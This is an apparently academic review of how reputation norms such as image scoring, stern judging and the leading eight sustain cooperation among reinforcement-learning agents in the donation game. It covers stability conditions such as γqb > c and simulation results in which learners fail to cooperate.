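# Reputation and cooperation among reinforcement-learning agents when partners and payoffs change

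## Reputation, learning and a changing game: the ideas needed

Indirect reciprocity sustains cooperation through reputation. An agent gives up some of its own payoff to help another that may never return the favour, others hear of it, and later partners help that agent because of its good reputation. Direct reciprocity, which is more familiar, requires the same two individuals to meet repeatedly. It relies on each individual's memory of its own past partners, whereas indirect reciprocity relies on a memory shared by the whole group (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*).

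Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, where a few predefined strategies compete in a game with fixed payoffs. Computer scientists have since asked whether reputation also supports cooperation among reinforcement-learning agents, which start without a strategy and learn by trial and error to collect more reward. The game itself may also change while the agents play it. Most published models include only two of learning, reputation and a changing game. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, combine learning with reputation but keep the payoffs fixed. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, combine reputation with changing payoffs, but their strategies spread by imitation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*,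 study learning with reputation and learning with changing payoffs in separate models.

### The donation game

Nearly all of this work uses the donation game. Cooperating costs the actor an amount c and gives the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c and c greater than 0. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Geng and colleagues run most of their simulations of this game with b = 5 and c = 1, which are the default values in what follows. When both agents choose at the same time, each agent's payoff is:

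| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| **Agent defects** | b = 5 | 0 |

Defection earns 5 against a cooperating partner and 0 against a defecting one, while cooperation earns 4 and −1. Defection is better by c in both cases, so in a single encounter an agent earns more by defecting, whatever it believes about its partner. Two agents who reason this way earn 0 each, although they could have earned 4 each by cooperating. The game is therefore a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Mistakes and random moves do not change the conclusion, because the gap is the same whatever the partner does. Geng and colleagues show that mutual defection is the only pair of best responses however often the agents act at random.

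Some models use a one-sided version, in which a donor decides whether to help a passive recipient. Examples are *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) and *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024). The dilemma is the same, but a learner gives up payoff by helping in one encounter and receives help in another. In Smit and Santos's model, recipients credit whatever they receive to their own most recent action as a donor. They think this delay makes learning slightly less consistent.

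### Reputation and social norms

A reputation is a label, usually good or bad, that an agent carries because of its past actions. In most models it is public, meaning everyone sees the same label for a given agent. This agreement could come from gossip over an efficient network, or from a central judge who watches encounters and announces verdicts. When reputations are private, each observer keeps its own labels, and two observers may disagree. Even when reputations are public, an agent may not see its partner's, so some models include an observation probability q, the chance that it does.

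The social norm is the rule that turns an observed action into a new reputation. A first-order norm uses only the action. A second-order norm also uses the reputation of the partner on the receiving end, and a third-order norm adds the actor's own reputation before the encounter. Four norms recur throughout the literature:

| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
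|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Each entry is the actor's new reputation. The four norms agree about actions toward a good partner and differ only over actions toward a bad one. Cooperating with a bad partner and defecting against one can each be judged good or bad, so the four norms cover every possible combination.

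The difference matters when agents make mistakes. Suppose every agent is a discriminator, which helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and one of them refuses a good partner by mistake. It becomes bad, so its next partner refuses it. Under image scoring, that partner also becomes bad, even though it acted as a discriminator should, and so does the next agent that refuses it. Under stern judging and simple standing, the partner that refuses a bad agent stays good. Shunning is the harshest norm here, because an agent that meets a bad partner becomes bad whether it helps or not. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, attribute the success of that norm in their evolutionary model to its lack of ambiguity, with relentless punishment but prompt forgiveness once the offender behaves well.

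Researchers usually build such errors into their models. An agent who means to help sometimes fails to, and an observer sometimes assigns the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues set both error rates at 2%, while Anastassacos and colleagues flip one assigned label in a thousand. The errors keep some bad labels in circulation even among well-meaning agents. They also ensure that a simulation's starting labels stop mattering in the long run.

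An agent's strategy, not the norm, determines how it acts on the labels. Three strategies are usually considered: the discriminator, unconditional cooperation (always help) and unconditional defection (never help). But a strategy that responds to both agents' reputations has to specify an action for each of four situations, which gives 16 possible strategies.

The best-known theoretical result is Ohtsuki and Iwasa's "leading eight", the eight pairs of norm and strategy they found to be both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. A pair is evolutionarily stable if its strategy, once common, does better than any rare alternative. They searched 4,096 pairs, combining 16 strategies with the 256 possible third-order norms. There are 256 because a third-order norm assigns one of two verdicts to each of eight combinations of the actor's reputation, the partner's reputation and the action.

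Murase and Hilbe, who use "social norm" for the whole pair, summarize what the eight have in common. Good agents help good partners and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good partner becomes bad. A good agent refuses a bad partner and stays good, because the refusal counts as justified punishment. A bad agent who helps a good partner becomes good again. These principles fix five of the eight verdicts. They leave open the verdict on a good agent who helps a bad partner and the two verdicts on a bad agent who either helps or refuses another bad agent. Each of these three verdicts can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. The principles also determine the strategy, except when a bad agent meets another bad agent. In that case, it helps only if helping would restore its good reputation and refusing would not.

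Stern judging and simple standing, each paired with the discriminator, belong to the leading eight. Image scoring and shunning do not, because under both a good agent loses its good reputation by refusing to cooperate with a bad partner. Murase and Hilbe find that, when errors are rare, all eight pairs are stable whenever the benefit of cooperation exceeds its cost. They also recover a second class of stable cooperative pairs, the "secondary sixteen".

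### Imitation and learning from one's own rewards

"Evolutionarily stable" presupposes a particular account of how behaviour changes. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their carriers have more offspring or because others copy them. The standard description is the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, π the average payoff of that strategy and π̄ the average payoff of everyone, then

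dx/dt = x (π − π̄).

A strategy that earns more than the average becomes more common, and one that earns less becomes less common. In a population of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors without reputations, where a share x cooperates, cooperators earn 5x − 1 on average, defectors earn 5x, and the population average is 4x. The equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture, so cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start.

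To copy successful agents, an agent must know what others earn. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, regard this as a weakness of imitation as a model of people. They cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving up to 38% unexplained, and others in which people respond to their neighbours' actions rather than their neighbours' earnings. For artificial agents the objection is more practical, because an agent may have no access to others' rewards.

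An independent learner needs no such access. It updates its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, from its own rewards only, and it treats the other agents as part of its environment. The most common method in this literature is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(o, a), for each observation o and action a. The number is the agent's current estimate of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a after seeing o and chooses well from then on. After each encounter the agent corrects the relevant entry:

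Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received and o′ is the next observation, for example the reputation of the next partner. The term max Q(o′, a′) is the highest value in the table for o′ across all available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, which is the action's value judged from this encounter minus the agent's earlier estimate.

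Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent values helping a good partner at 10. The agent and a good partner help each other, and the agent receives a reward of 4. The next partner is also good, and the highest entry for that observation is again 10. This encounter gives a value of 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 10.3. With γ = 0, it would have counted only the reward of 4. The rewards of a good reputation come in later encounters, so reputation can influence a learner only through the term that γ multiplies.

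The designer chooses what an agent observes. In the work of Anastassacos and colleagues, agents base their choice on the partner's reputation when they learn how to use labels. In that of Geng and colleagues, agents also see their own reputation, which gives four possible observations. With two actions, each agent's table then holds eight numbers.

Most of these agents choose actions with the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest value in its table, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random. A random pick can also land on the preferred action, so an agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 takes the other action in 5% of its moves. Without exploration, an agent that began by defecting might never learn the value of cooperating.

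Low exploration can also lead agents to cooperate when they have no incentive to. Geng and colleagues examine two identical Q-learners in the plain donation game, with no reputations, who update after every encounter. If the learners start with sufficiently optimistic estimates and ε is below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1, they settle into cooperating more often than not. This happens because each agent updates the estimate for its preferred action often and the other estimate rarely. When both switch to defection, their estimate for defection falls quickly while their estimate for cooperation stays high, so they soon return to cooperating. Defection is the better action throughout, and the effect disappears with more exploration. A high cooperation rate in a simulation is therefore not enough to show that agents have an incentive to cooperate.

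Actor-critic learning is the main alternative to Q-learning. The agent keeps action probabilities (the actor) separate from value estimates (the critic), and it raises the probability of any action whose estimated value is above the average for that observation.

In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out that the replicator equation describes both imitation and individual learning. The shares of different types in an evolving population correspond to the action probabilities of a single learning agent. Geng and colleagues derive an equation of this form for actor-critic learning. But an evolutionary stability analysis compares the overall payoffs of complete strategies from a list fixed in advance, while a learner compares single actions at a single observation and has to build a strategy such as the discriminator from those choices. A proof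 that the discriminator beats its rivals on a list of three strategies therefore does not by itself show that a learner will build it.

### Four things that can fluctuate

Studies of cooperation in "changing" or "stochastic" environments can mean quite different things by those words.

Partners can change in two ways. First, agents in models of indirect reciprocity typically meet a randomly drawn partner in every round. In a population of 100, the size Geng and colleagues use for their reputation model, the chance of meeting the same partner again in the next encounter is 1 in 99. Agents can therefore hardly retaliate against a particular individual and have to rely on reputation labels instead. Second, when partners are also learning, their behaviour shifts over time, so a good label may predict help early in training and refusal later, or the reverse.

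Payoffs can vary by chance. The benefit of a favour, b, might depend on the weather and be high in some rounds and low in others, regardless of what anyone did before. This variation gives an agent no new reason to cooperate, but it can make the value of an action harder to estimate.

Payoffs can instead respond to behaviour, as when overfishing depletes a stock. The payoff state is the condition of the environment that sets the current values of b and c, and environmental feedback is the change in that state caused by how much the agents cooperate. One model by Geng and colleagues has learning and a changing game but no reputations. In it, b is 5 in a productive state and 2 in a degraded one, and c is 1 in both. Mutual cooperation preserves or restores the productive state, and a single defection leads to the degraded state in the next round. Defection therefore reduces later payoffs even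 if nobody remembers who defected. This incentive is separate from reputation, and a model that contains both has to represent them separately.

The last source of fluctuation is the learning process, which is noisy even when the game never changes. An agent estimates the value of an action from a limited number of encounters, so a run of unusual partners will push the estimate up or down. Many algorithms average over a batch of B encounters before each update. Geng and colleagues calculate that the noise is then proportional to 1/√B, so an agent that learns from batches of 16 faces twice as much noise as one that learns from batches of 64. They compare this noise with the chance fluctuations in small biological populations, which follow the same square-root rule, shrinking as the population grows.

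### Stability and reachability

The claim that reputation "sustains" cooperation has two meanings, and a good deal of apparent disagreement in this field comes from mixing them.

Cooperation is stable if it persists once established. For learners, the test is whether the cooperative policy is a strict best response, meaning that its action at every observation earns more than any other action there, given what the others do. Geng and colleagues prove that if every agent's policy is a strict best response, the set of policies is stable under ε-greedy Q-learning, provided the values are calculated with the agents' exploration included. Intuitively, if the best action at each observation leads the alternatives by some margin, a disturbance to the estimates smaller than half that margin cannot change which action ranks first. The agents keep behaving as before, so their experience stays the same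 and the estimates drift back to where they were. The proof assumes slow learning and averages out the noise of small samples.

Reachability means that agents arrive at cooperation from a different starting point, such as general defection or random behaviour. Several outcomes can be stable at once, in which case the starting point affects which one the agents reach. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is its basin of attraction. In Smit and Santos's model, unconditional defection is stable under every norm, because a lone agent who helps in a population of defectors loses payoff and gains nothing in return. They therefore use separate methods to study which states are stable and which ones learners converge to.

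Imitation alone can produce basins of attraction, where the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. For discriminators against unconditional defectors with fixed payoffs, Jiang and colleagues put the tipping point at c/b divided by a correction for errors. With b = 5, c = 1 and their error rates of 2%, discriminators spread if they make up more than about 21% of the population and die out below that. The norm doesn't affect this threshold, because both strategies defect against bad partners, but it matters once unconditional cooperators are present. In *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, populations under stern judging, simple standing or shunning end up with either all discriminators or all defectors, depending on their starting mix. Under image scoring, discriminators and cooperators can coexist for a while, but the mixture drifts until defectors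 take over. These results cover reputation only, without individual learning or a changing game.

For learners, the two meanings separate most clearly in a setting without reputations. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, study two agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember the previous round. One robustly cooperative pair of strategies is stable if the agents care enough about the future and explore little, but how often they reach it depends on how they learn. With perfect information and a learning rate of 1, they reach it from at most 1 in 64 of the possible starting points. With slower learning, but still without sampling noise, the share rises to at most 40–50%. When the agents learn from finite batches, it passes 80%, apparently because random fluctuations dislodge them from the other outcomes more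 easily than from the cooperative one.

Measured reachability also depends on the agents' initial value estimates. Barfuss and Meylahn draw these at random, whereas Geng and colleagues set them so that every agent initially prefers to defect whatever it observes, which is a harder test.

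## The view that reputation sustains cooperation when learners value the future

The most optimistic position is that reputation gives self-interested learners enough reason to cooperate if they give enough weight to later rewards. It draws on more than thirty years of work on evolution and repeated games, and on a 2026 proof that the central condition carries over to reinforcement learning. All of this work combines reputation with changing partners, but with fixed payoffs.

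### Image scoring and the chance of being recognised

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 100 agents in the one-sided donation game, with b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each agent had a score between −5 and +5, which started at zero, rose by one when the agent helped and fell by one when it refused. Each agent's strategy was the minimum score a partner needed to receive help, and the possible thresholds ranged from helping everyone to helping no one. Each generation had 125 encounters, so an agent took part in 2.5 on average, and agents then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. Starting from a random mixture, the whole population had the threshold 0 after 166 generations, which is the strictest threshold at which an agent still helps a newcomer. The same two agents met again too rarely for direct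 reciprocity to explain the result.

Cooperation depended on donors looking at the partner's score. Between 55% and 80% of encounters were cooperative in variants where donors considered both their own score and the partner's, but fewer than 0.1% were when donors considered only their own.

To find out when this kind of cooperation is stable, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scores to two labels, good and bad, which depend only on an agent's last action as a donor. They also reduced the strategies to two, the discriminator and unconditional defection. A discriminator sees its partner's label with probability q and treats an unknown partner as good. After each round, another follows with probability w. Discriminators, once common, do better than rare defectors only if

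q > c/b

and the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), is greater than (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, 1.57 rounds are enough.

Both conditions follow from what a good label is worth. Helping costs c now. The label it earns lasts until the agent's next turn as a donor, when a new action replaces it. In every round the agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so the number of times it can expect to be a recipient before then is

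w/2 + (w/2)² + (w/2)³ + … = w/(2 − w).

On each of these occasions, a discriminating partner sees the label with probability q, in which case a good label earns the learner b more than a bad one. Helping is therefore worthwhile if qb × w/(2 − w) > c. When the game is almost certain to continue, w/(2 − w) is close to 1, and the condition is approximately q > c/b. Nowak and Sigmund compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b. In their model, the probability of knowing the partner's reputation takes the place of relatedness.

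In the simulations, cooperation came and went in endless cycles when a few offspring adopted a random strategy. Discriminators displaced defectors, but unconditional cooperators then spread by chance, because in a population without defectors they earn as much as discriminators. Once there were enough of them, defectors could return. Cooperation was also less common when a smaller share of the group saw each encounter. With about ten observers per encounter, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

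### Which norms work

Economists had already approached the problem through the theory of repeated games, in which players choose their strategies with future payoffs in mind. Its folk theorem is, roughly, that players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended it to agents who change partners. An agent that defects against one partner faces sanctions from others. Kandori gives an example in which these sanctions sustain cooperation even though each agent knows only its own experience. If agents carry labels that the community updates systematically, they can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

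Kandori's result shows that suitable norms exist, but not which simple norms work. In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) addressed this question for two labels by checking all 4,096 pairs of norm and strategy. They tested whether a rare agent with another strategy could do better when everyone else used the pair, and how much cooperation the pair produced. The second test is necessary because unconditional defection passes the first under any norm. Their analysis allowed for errors in carrying out intended help and in reporting it to the public. Only the leading eight did well on both tests.

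Murase and Hilbe define success more exactly, with two conditions. The share of cooperative actions must approach 100% as errors become rare, and any rare deviant must earn strictly less than everyone else when error rates are small but positive. Deviants may change how they act but not how the population judges them, since a few agents cannot change a public norm.

Image scoring is not one of the leading eight norms because it penalises agents for refusing to help bad partners. *A theoretical study on the evolution of cooperation in social relationships* (2006) gives this lack of justified punishment as the reason Nowak and Sigmund's discriminator cannot be a lasting outcome of evolution. Justified punishment also puts the unconditional cooperators behind the cycles at a disadvantage. Under a leading-eight norm, an agent that helps a bad partner loses c, though it could have kept its good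 label by refusing. Unconditional cooperators therefore get lower payoffs than discriminators whenever errors leave some bad agents in the population.

These norms can tolerate many errors. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate how much more an agent with a good label will earn in the long run than an otherwise identical agent with a bad one. Stern judging with discriminators is an easy case. The two agents differ only until their next turn as donors, when both act in the same way and earn the same label. On average each is a recipient once before then, and the good agent receives b while the bad one receives nothing. A good label is therefore worth exactly b. If observers assign the wrong label with probability μ, helping a good partner raises the chance of a good label from μ to 1 − μ, so it pays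 when

(1 − 2μ) b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators remain stable until observers mislabel 40% of all actions.

### A stability theorem for learners

The calculation by Glynatsi and colleagues counts all future rounds equally, but learners discount later rewards. All the results so far also compare complete strategies, while learners adjust one action at a time. Geng and colleagues connect these results to learners with a theorem that strict best responses are stable, which they then apply to reputation.

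The theorem covers both actor-critic learning and Q-learning. In both, a strict best response is a stable rest point, where the expected update is zero and to which the learners return after a small disturbance. The action values used in the test are calculated as if everyone follows the given policies from then on.

In Q-learning, discounting makes a disturbance die out if it is too small to change the agents' behaviour. As long as behaviour stays the same, each action leads to the same rewards and next observations with the same probabilities. An update moves an estimate toward the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next observation. If no estimate in the table is off by more than 1, the expected target of the update is off by at most γ, which is less than 1. Repeated updates therefore shrink the errors toward zero, provided the agents keep exploring, because an estimate can recover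 only if the agent sometimes tries the corresponding action.

Actor-critic learners shift probability between actions gradually instead of switching sharply to a preferred one. Near a strict best response, every other action is worth less than the prescribed one, so the probabilities of the other actions decay exponentially. This part of the analysis assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor, so that the value estimates are accurate when the policy changes.

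For Q-learning, a partial converse also holds. If a policy prescribes an action that is strictly worse than another at any observation, no rest point has that policy as its unique preferred one. To check whether learners can sustain a cooperative policy, one can therefore solve a set of linear equations for the action values under that policy and see which action has the highest value at each observation. Geng and colleagues also prove that a policy that passes this test without exploration still passes it when exploration is rare.

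The theorem appeals to proponents of the optimistic view because it requires little of the agents. They don't need to see anyone else's rewards, recognise individual partners or know that a social norm exists. But the theorem only addresses whether cooperation is stable once the agents reach it, and doesn't show that they will.

### How much learners must value the future

In Geng and colleagues' reputation model, two randomly drawn agents play the donation game at each step. Each sees the other's label with probability q and treats the other as good if the label is unseen. Both choose at the same time, and each then receives a new label under image scoring. The model makes agents defect when they see a bad label, so they learn only whether to help a partner they treat as good. An agent that learns to help is a discriminator, and one that doesn't is an unconditional defector.

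Suppose that everyone is good, everyone discriminates and exploration is negligible. An agent meets a good partner and considers refusing just this once. Its payoffs are:

| Choice now | This encounter | Next encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Help | b − c | b − c |
| Refuse | b | (1 − q)b − c |

Refusing doesn't affect what the agent receives in this encounter, because the partner responds to the label the agent already has. It saves c. The agent's label then turns bad. With probability q the next partner sees the bad label and refuses, and otherwise it treats the agent as good and helps. The agent helps that next partner in either case, which restores its good label, so from the third encounter on the two rows would be identical. Refusing therefore gains c now and loses qb one step later. A learner gives that loss a weight of γ, so helping is better if

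γqb > c.

The same condition applies to an agent that already has a bad label. Its current partner may refuse it, but that doesn't depend on what the agent chooses now, so the loss cancels out of the comparison.

With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, the condition is 4.5γ > 1, so γ must exceed 0.222. At γ = 0.2, helping is worth 0.1 less than refusing, and at γ = 0.5 it is worth 1.25 more. The next table gives this threshold for other cases. "None" means that even the most patient learner would refuse.

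| Benefit relative to cost | q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2 | 0.5 | 0.556 | none | none |
| b/c = 5 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.4 | none |
| b/c = 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Patience and information can substitute for each other only up to a point. Since γ is below 1, q must exceed c/b, which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition. In their model, helping is advantageous if qb × w/(2 − w) exceeds c, which is exactly the learners' condition with w/(2 − w) in place of γ. The 1.57 rounds needed for b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9 correspond to w = 0.364, which gives w/(2 − w) = 0.222. The chance of another round, w, depends on the agents' situation, while the discount factor, γ, is a setting of the learning algorithm that the designer of an artificial agent can choose.

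A little exploration hardly changes the result. If agents explore at a rate of 0.01, a partner that sees a good label still helps 99.5% of the time, and the threshold rises from 0.222 to 0.223.

The derivation also shows why this view treats changing partners as harmless. The agent never needs to meet the same partner again, as long as the next partner can see the label and acts on it. But the agent gives up c in one encounter to gain b in another, so the condition depends on the value of the next encounter, which is constant in this model.

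### The leading eight

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, point out that agents under image scoring never have a strict incentive to help good partners while refusing bad ones, which is why the forced defection in Geng and colleagues' model matters. The leading eight don't need that restriction. For these norms, Geng and colleagues show that when agents always see their partner's label and explore very little, all eight strategies are stable if and only if

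γ > c/b.

It may seem surprising that eight different norms share one threshold. The reason becomes clear from checking the four possible observations in turn, again in a population where almost everyone is good:

- **A good agent meets a good partner.** Helping keeps the good label and refusing loses it. A bad label costs b in the next encounter, so helping pays if γb > c.
- **A bad agent meets a good partner.** Helping restores the good label and refusing doesn't, so the condition is the same.
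- **A good agent meets a bad partner.** Refusing keeps the good label and saves c. Helping costs c and can at best leave the agent with the same label. Refusing is better for any γ.
- **A bad agent meets a bad partner.** The strategy prescribes help only if the norm rewards helping with a good label and gives a bad one for refusing. In that case the condition is again γb > c. Under the other norms helping brings no advantage, and refusing is better for any γ.

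The differences between the eight norms don't make the condition stricter. With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must exceed 0.2 for all eight. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes b > c, which is the result Murase and Hilbe obtained for evolving populations with rare errors. Geng and colleagues prove that the values change continuously as q falls below 1, so a policy that is strictly best at q = 1 remains strictly best when agents occasionally miss a label.

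The threshold c/b also appears in their analysis of direct reciprocity. When the same two learners play each other repeatedly, Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then never again, is stable for γ > c/b when exploration is very rare. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round, needs γ > c/(b − c), or 0.25 in the default game. With reliable public labels, then, learners who keep meeting strangers need no more patience than learners with a permanent partner, which is probably the strongest point in favour of the optimistic view.

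### The simulations

To test the image-scoring condition, Geng and colleagues simulated populations of 100 Q-learners with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. The agents updated their estimates from batches of 64 samples with a learning rate of 0.1, and their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01. All the agents started out preferring unconditional defection but, on average over 100 independent runs, came to prefer the discriminator policy.

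This is good evidence that learners can find and keep the cooperative policy, but the test conditions were favourable. The discount factor of 0.999 was far above the threshold of 0.222, so the runs show that agents can learn to cooperate when the incentive is strong, but not that cooperation fails where the formula predicts. The agents were also well informed. Each saw its partner's label 90% of the time, whereas Nowak and Sigmund's groups of 100, in which cooperation did poorly, had about ten observers per encounter. The agents initially preferred to defect, but at an exploration rate of 1 they chose at random whenever they had a choice, so they experienced a good deal of cooperation early on. The model also made them defect against partners they saw as bad, so they had to learn only half of the discriminator strategy.

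The matching runs for the leading eight also began with agents that preferred unconditional defection. Geng and colleagues report that agents can converge to each of the eight strategies, and they plot the shares of agents using each strategy and of unconditional defectors over time. These runs support a broader claim than the image-scoring ones because the norms themselves give agents a reason to refuse bad partners. But the plots omit parameter values, so it is hard to judge how patient or well informed the agents had to be. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape from defection in their main simulations to the sampling noise of learning from small batches, which the stability theorem leaves out. The values of b and c stayed fixed throughout both the image-scoring and the leading-eight runs.

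## The view that independent learners defect even under a good norm

The stability theorem describes what learners do once they cooperate. The sceptical view is that they rarely reach cooperation. The main evidence for this view is the 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, the first to combine reputation models and reinforcement learning in this way. They gave a small population of Q-learners one of the best norms known from the theory, reliable public labels and a high discount factor, but most of the agents still learned to defect.

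Learners have cooperated in later studies. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) reused much of the 2021 design and found that Q-learners cooperated with only reputation to help them, in a game equivalent to b/c = 3. Later work by Smit and Santos and by Geng and colleagues also reports populations that learn to cooperate, under somewhat different conditions. The 2021 result therefore shows only that learners can fail to cooperate under a good norm. Like the work behind the optimistic view, the 2021 study combines reputation with changing partners but keeps the payoffs fixed.

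### The experiment

Ten agents met in random pairs and played the donation game, with both choosing at once. The cost c was 1, and the benefit b varied between experiments. A central judge labelled every action by stern judging. Each episode consisted of 200 encounters. The agents learned from these and then cleared their memory, because older data would have described behaviour that the others had since abandoned. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. The exploration rate stayed at 0.1 so that agents could track one another's changing behaviour. Anastassacos and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds and calculated the level of cooperation from the rewards in the second half of training.

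In theory, the agents had a strong incentive to cooperate. At ε = 0.1, a discriminator helps a good partner 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so among discriminators a good label is worth 0.9b in the next encounter. With b = 5, helping is worthwhile for any γ above about 0.22, and these agents had a γ of 0.99.

Even so, cooperation reached only about 40% at b/c = 10. At b/c = 5, stern judging did almost no better than a norm that labels everyone bad whatever they do. Agents settled on defecting against everyone, whatever their labels. Because some moves are random, agents that prefer never to help still help 5% of the time. A population of discriminators would cooperate in only about 90% of encounters, because an agent that randomly refuses a good partner also loses its good label for a while. The 40% at b/c = 10 is less than halfway between these two rates.

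Evolutionary theory had predicted much more cooperation. For about ten agents at b/c = 5, Anastassacos and colleagues give the prediction as 75% in one place and 70% in another. It comes from *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016), which modelled small populations in which agents tend to copy others with higher payoffs. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since the learners' labels were wrong only 0.1% of the time. In the main results of Santos and colleagues, observers assign 1% of labels wrongly, agents misread a partner's label 1% of the time, and intended help fails 8% of the time.

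More importantly, the imitators choose among four ready-made strategies, including the discriminator. A Q-learner has to learn that strategy one action at a time, and it gives up some payoff each time it tries helping a good partner.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) concludes from the experiment, which Musolesi co-authored, that reputation alone is not a strong factor in the emergence of cooperation and works together with other mechanisms, such as punishment. This general conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the experiment tested only one effective norm, with one learning algorithm at one exploration rate.

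### Reputation as a stag hunt

Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the failure to the kind of game that reputation creates. An effective norm adds a cooperative equilibrium to the donation game, but general defection remains an equilibrium. They compare the resulting game to a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Foraging is safe, while hunting is risky because it goes badly if the other player forages. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a general version with payoffs ranked from highest to lowest: hunting together, foraging while the other hunts, foraging together, and hunting alone. The middle two payoffs may be equal.

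The donation game under stern judging meets these conditions if the choice is between two policies, discriminating and defecting. With b = 5 and c = 1, and leaving out errors, the average payoffs per encounter are:

| An agent's policy | Everyone else discriminates | Everyone else defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminate** | 4 | −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 0 |

Among discriminators, a lone defector always has a bad label and receives nothing. The −0.5 arises because a lone discriminator among defectors loses 1 whenever it helps a partner with a good label, and gets nothing back. About half the defectors have good labels at any time, since stern judging gives a good label for refusing a bad partner.

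Peysakhovich and Lerer describe how learners can slide toward the safe outcome. An agent that doubts whether its partner will hunt chooses to forage. Its partner sees this and becomes less willing to hunt, which confirms the first agent's doubt. The lower the payoff for hunting alone, the less doubt this takes. In their simulations, hunting together pays 2 and foraging pays 1. If a lone hunter earned 0, an agent should hunt when it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to hunt. If a lone hunter earned −8, that threshold would rise to 90%.

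By this measure, the reputation game is a mild stag hunt. A lone discriminator loses only 0.5 and would get 4 if everyone discriminated. The tipping point Jiang and colleagues calculated for imitators is also low, at about 21% discriminators. The stag-hunt comparison therefore explains why defection can persist, but explaining why ten learners end up defecting so reliably also requires an account of how they learn.

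### What learners experience early on

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that independent learners behave erratically at first, so an agent's early experience is a poor guide to the strategies that others will eventually adopt. They also note that each learner treats the others as an unchanging part of its environment.

Together these can start a shift toward defection. Suppose that at first the agents help about half the time, whatever label they see. A good label then brings no more help than a bad one, and helping still lowers the helper's payoff by 1, so agents are right to learn to defect. But each agent that switches to defection leaves fewer agents who might have learned to reward good labels, which would have made cooperation worthwhile.

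The design may also have made cooperation harder to learn. Unlike those of Geng and colleagues, these agents apparently saw only their partner's label, so their Q-tables would not include their own label, which is what their actions change. Q-learning accounts for future rewards through the highest estimated value at the next observation, but an agent's action doesn't affect the next partner's label. As long as everyone's policy stays the same, the estimates for helping and refusing will therefore tend to differ by exactly c in favour of refusing, however high γ is. Helping still brings later rewards, but the learner can't connect them to the action that earned them. Any lasting cooperation would have to come from estimates that lag behind changes in behaviour, as in the low-exploration effect that Geng and colleagues found without reputations.

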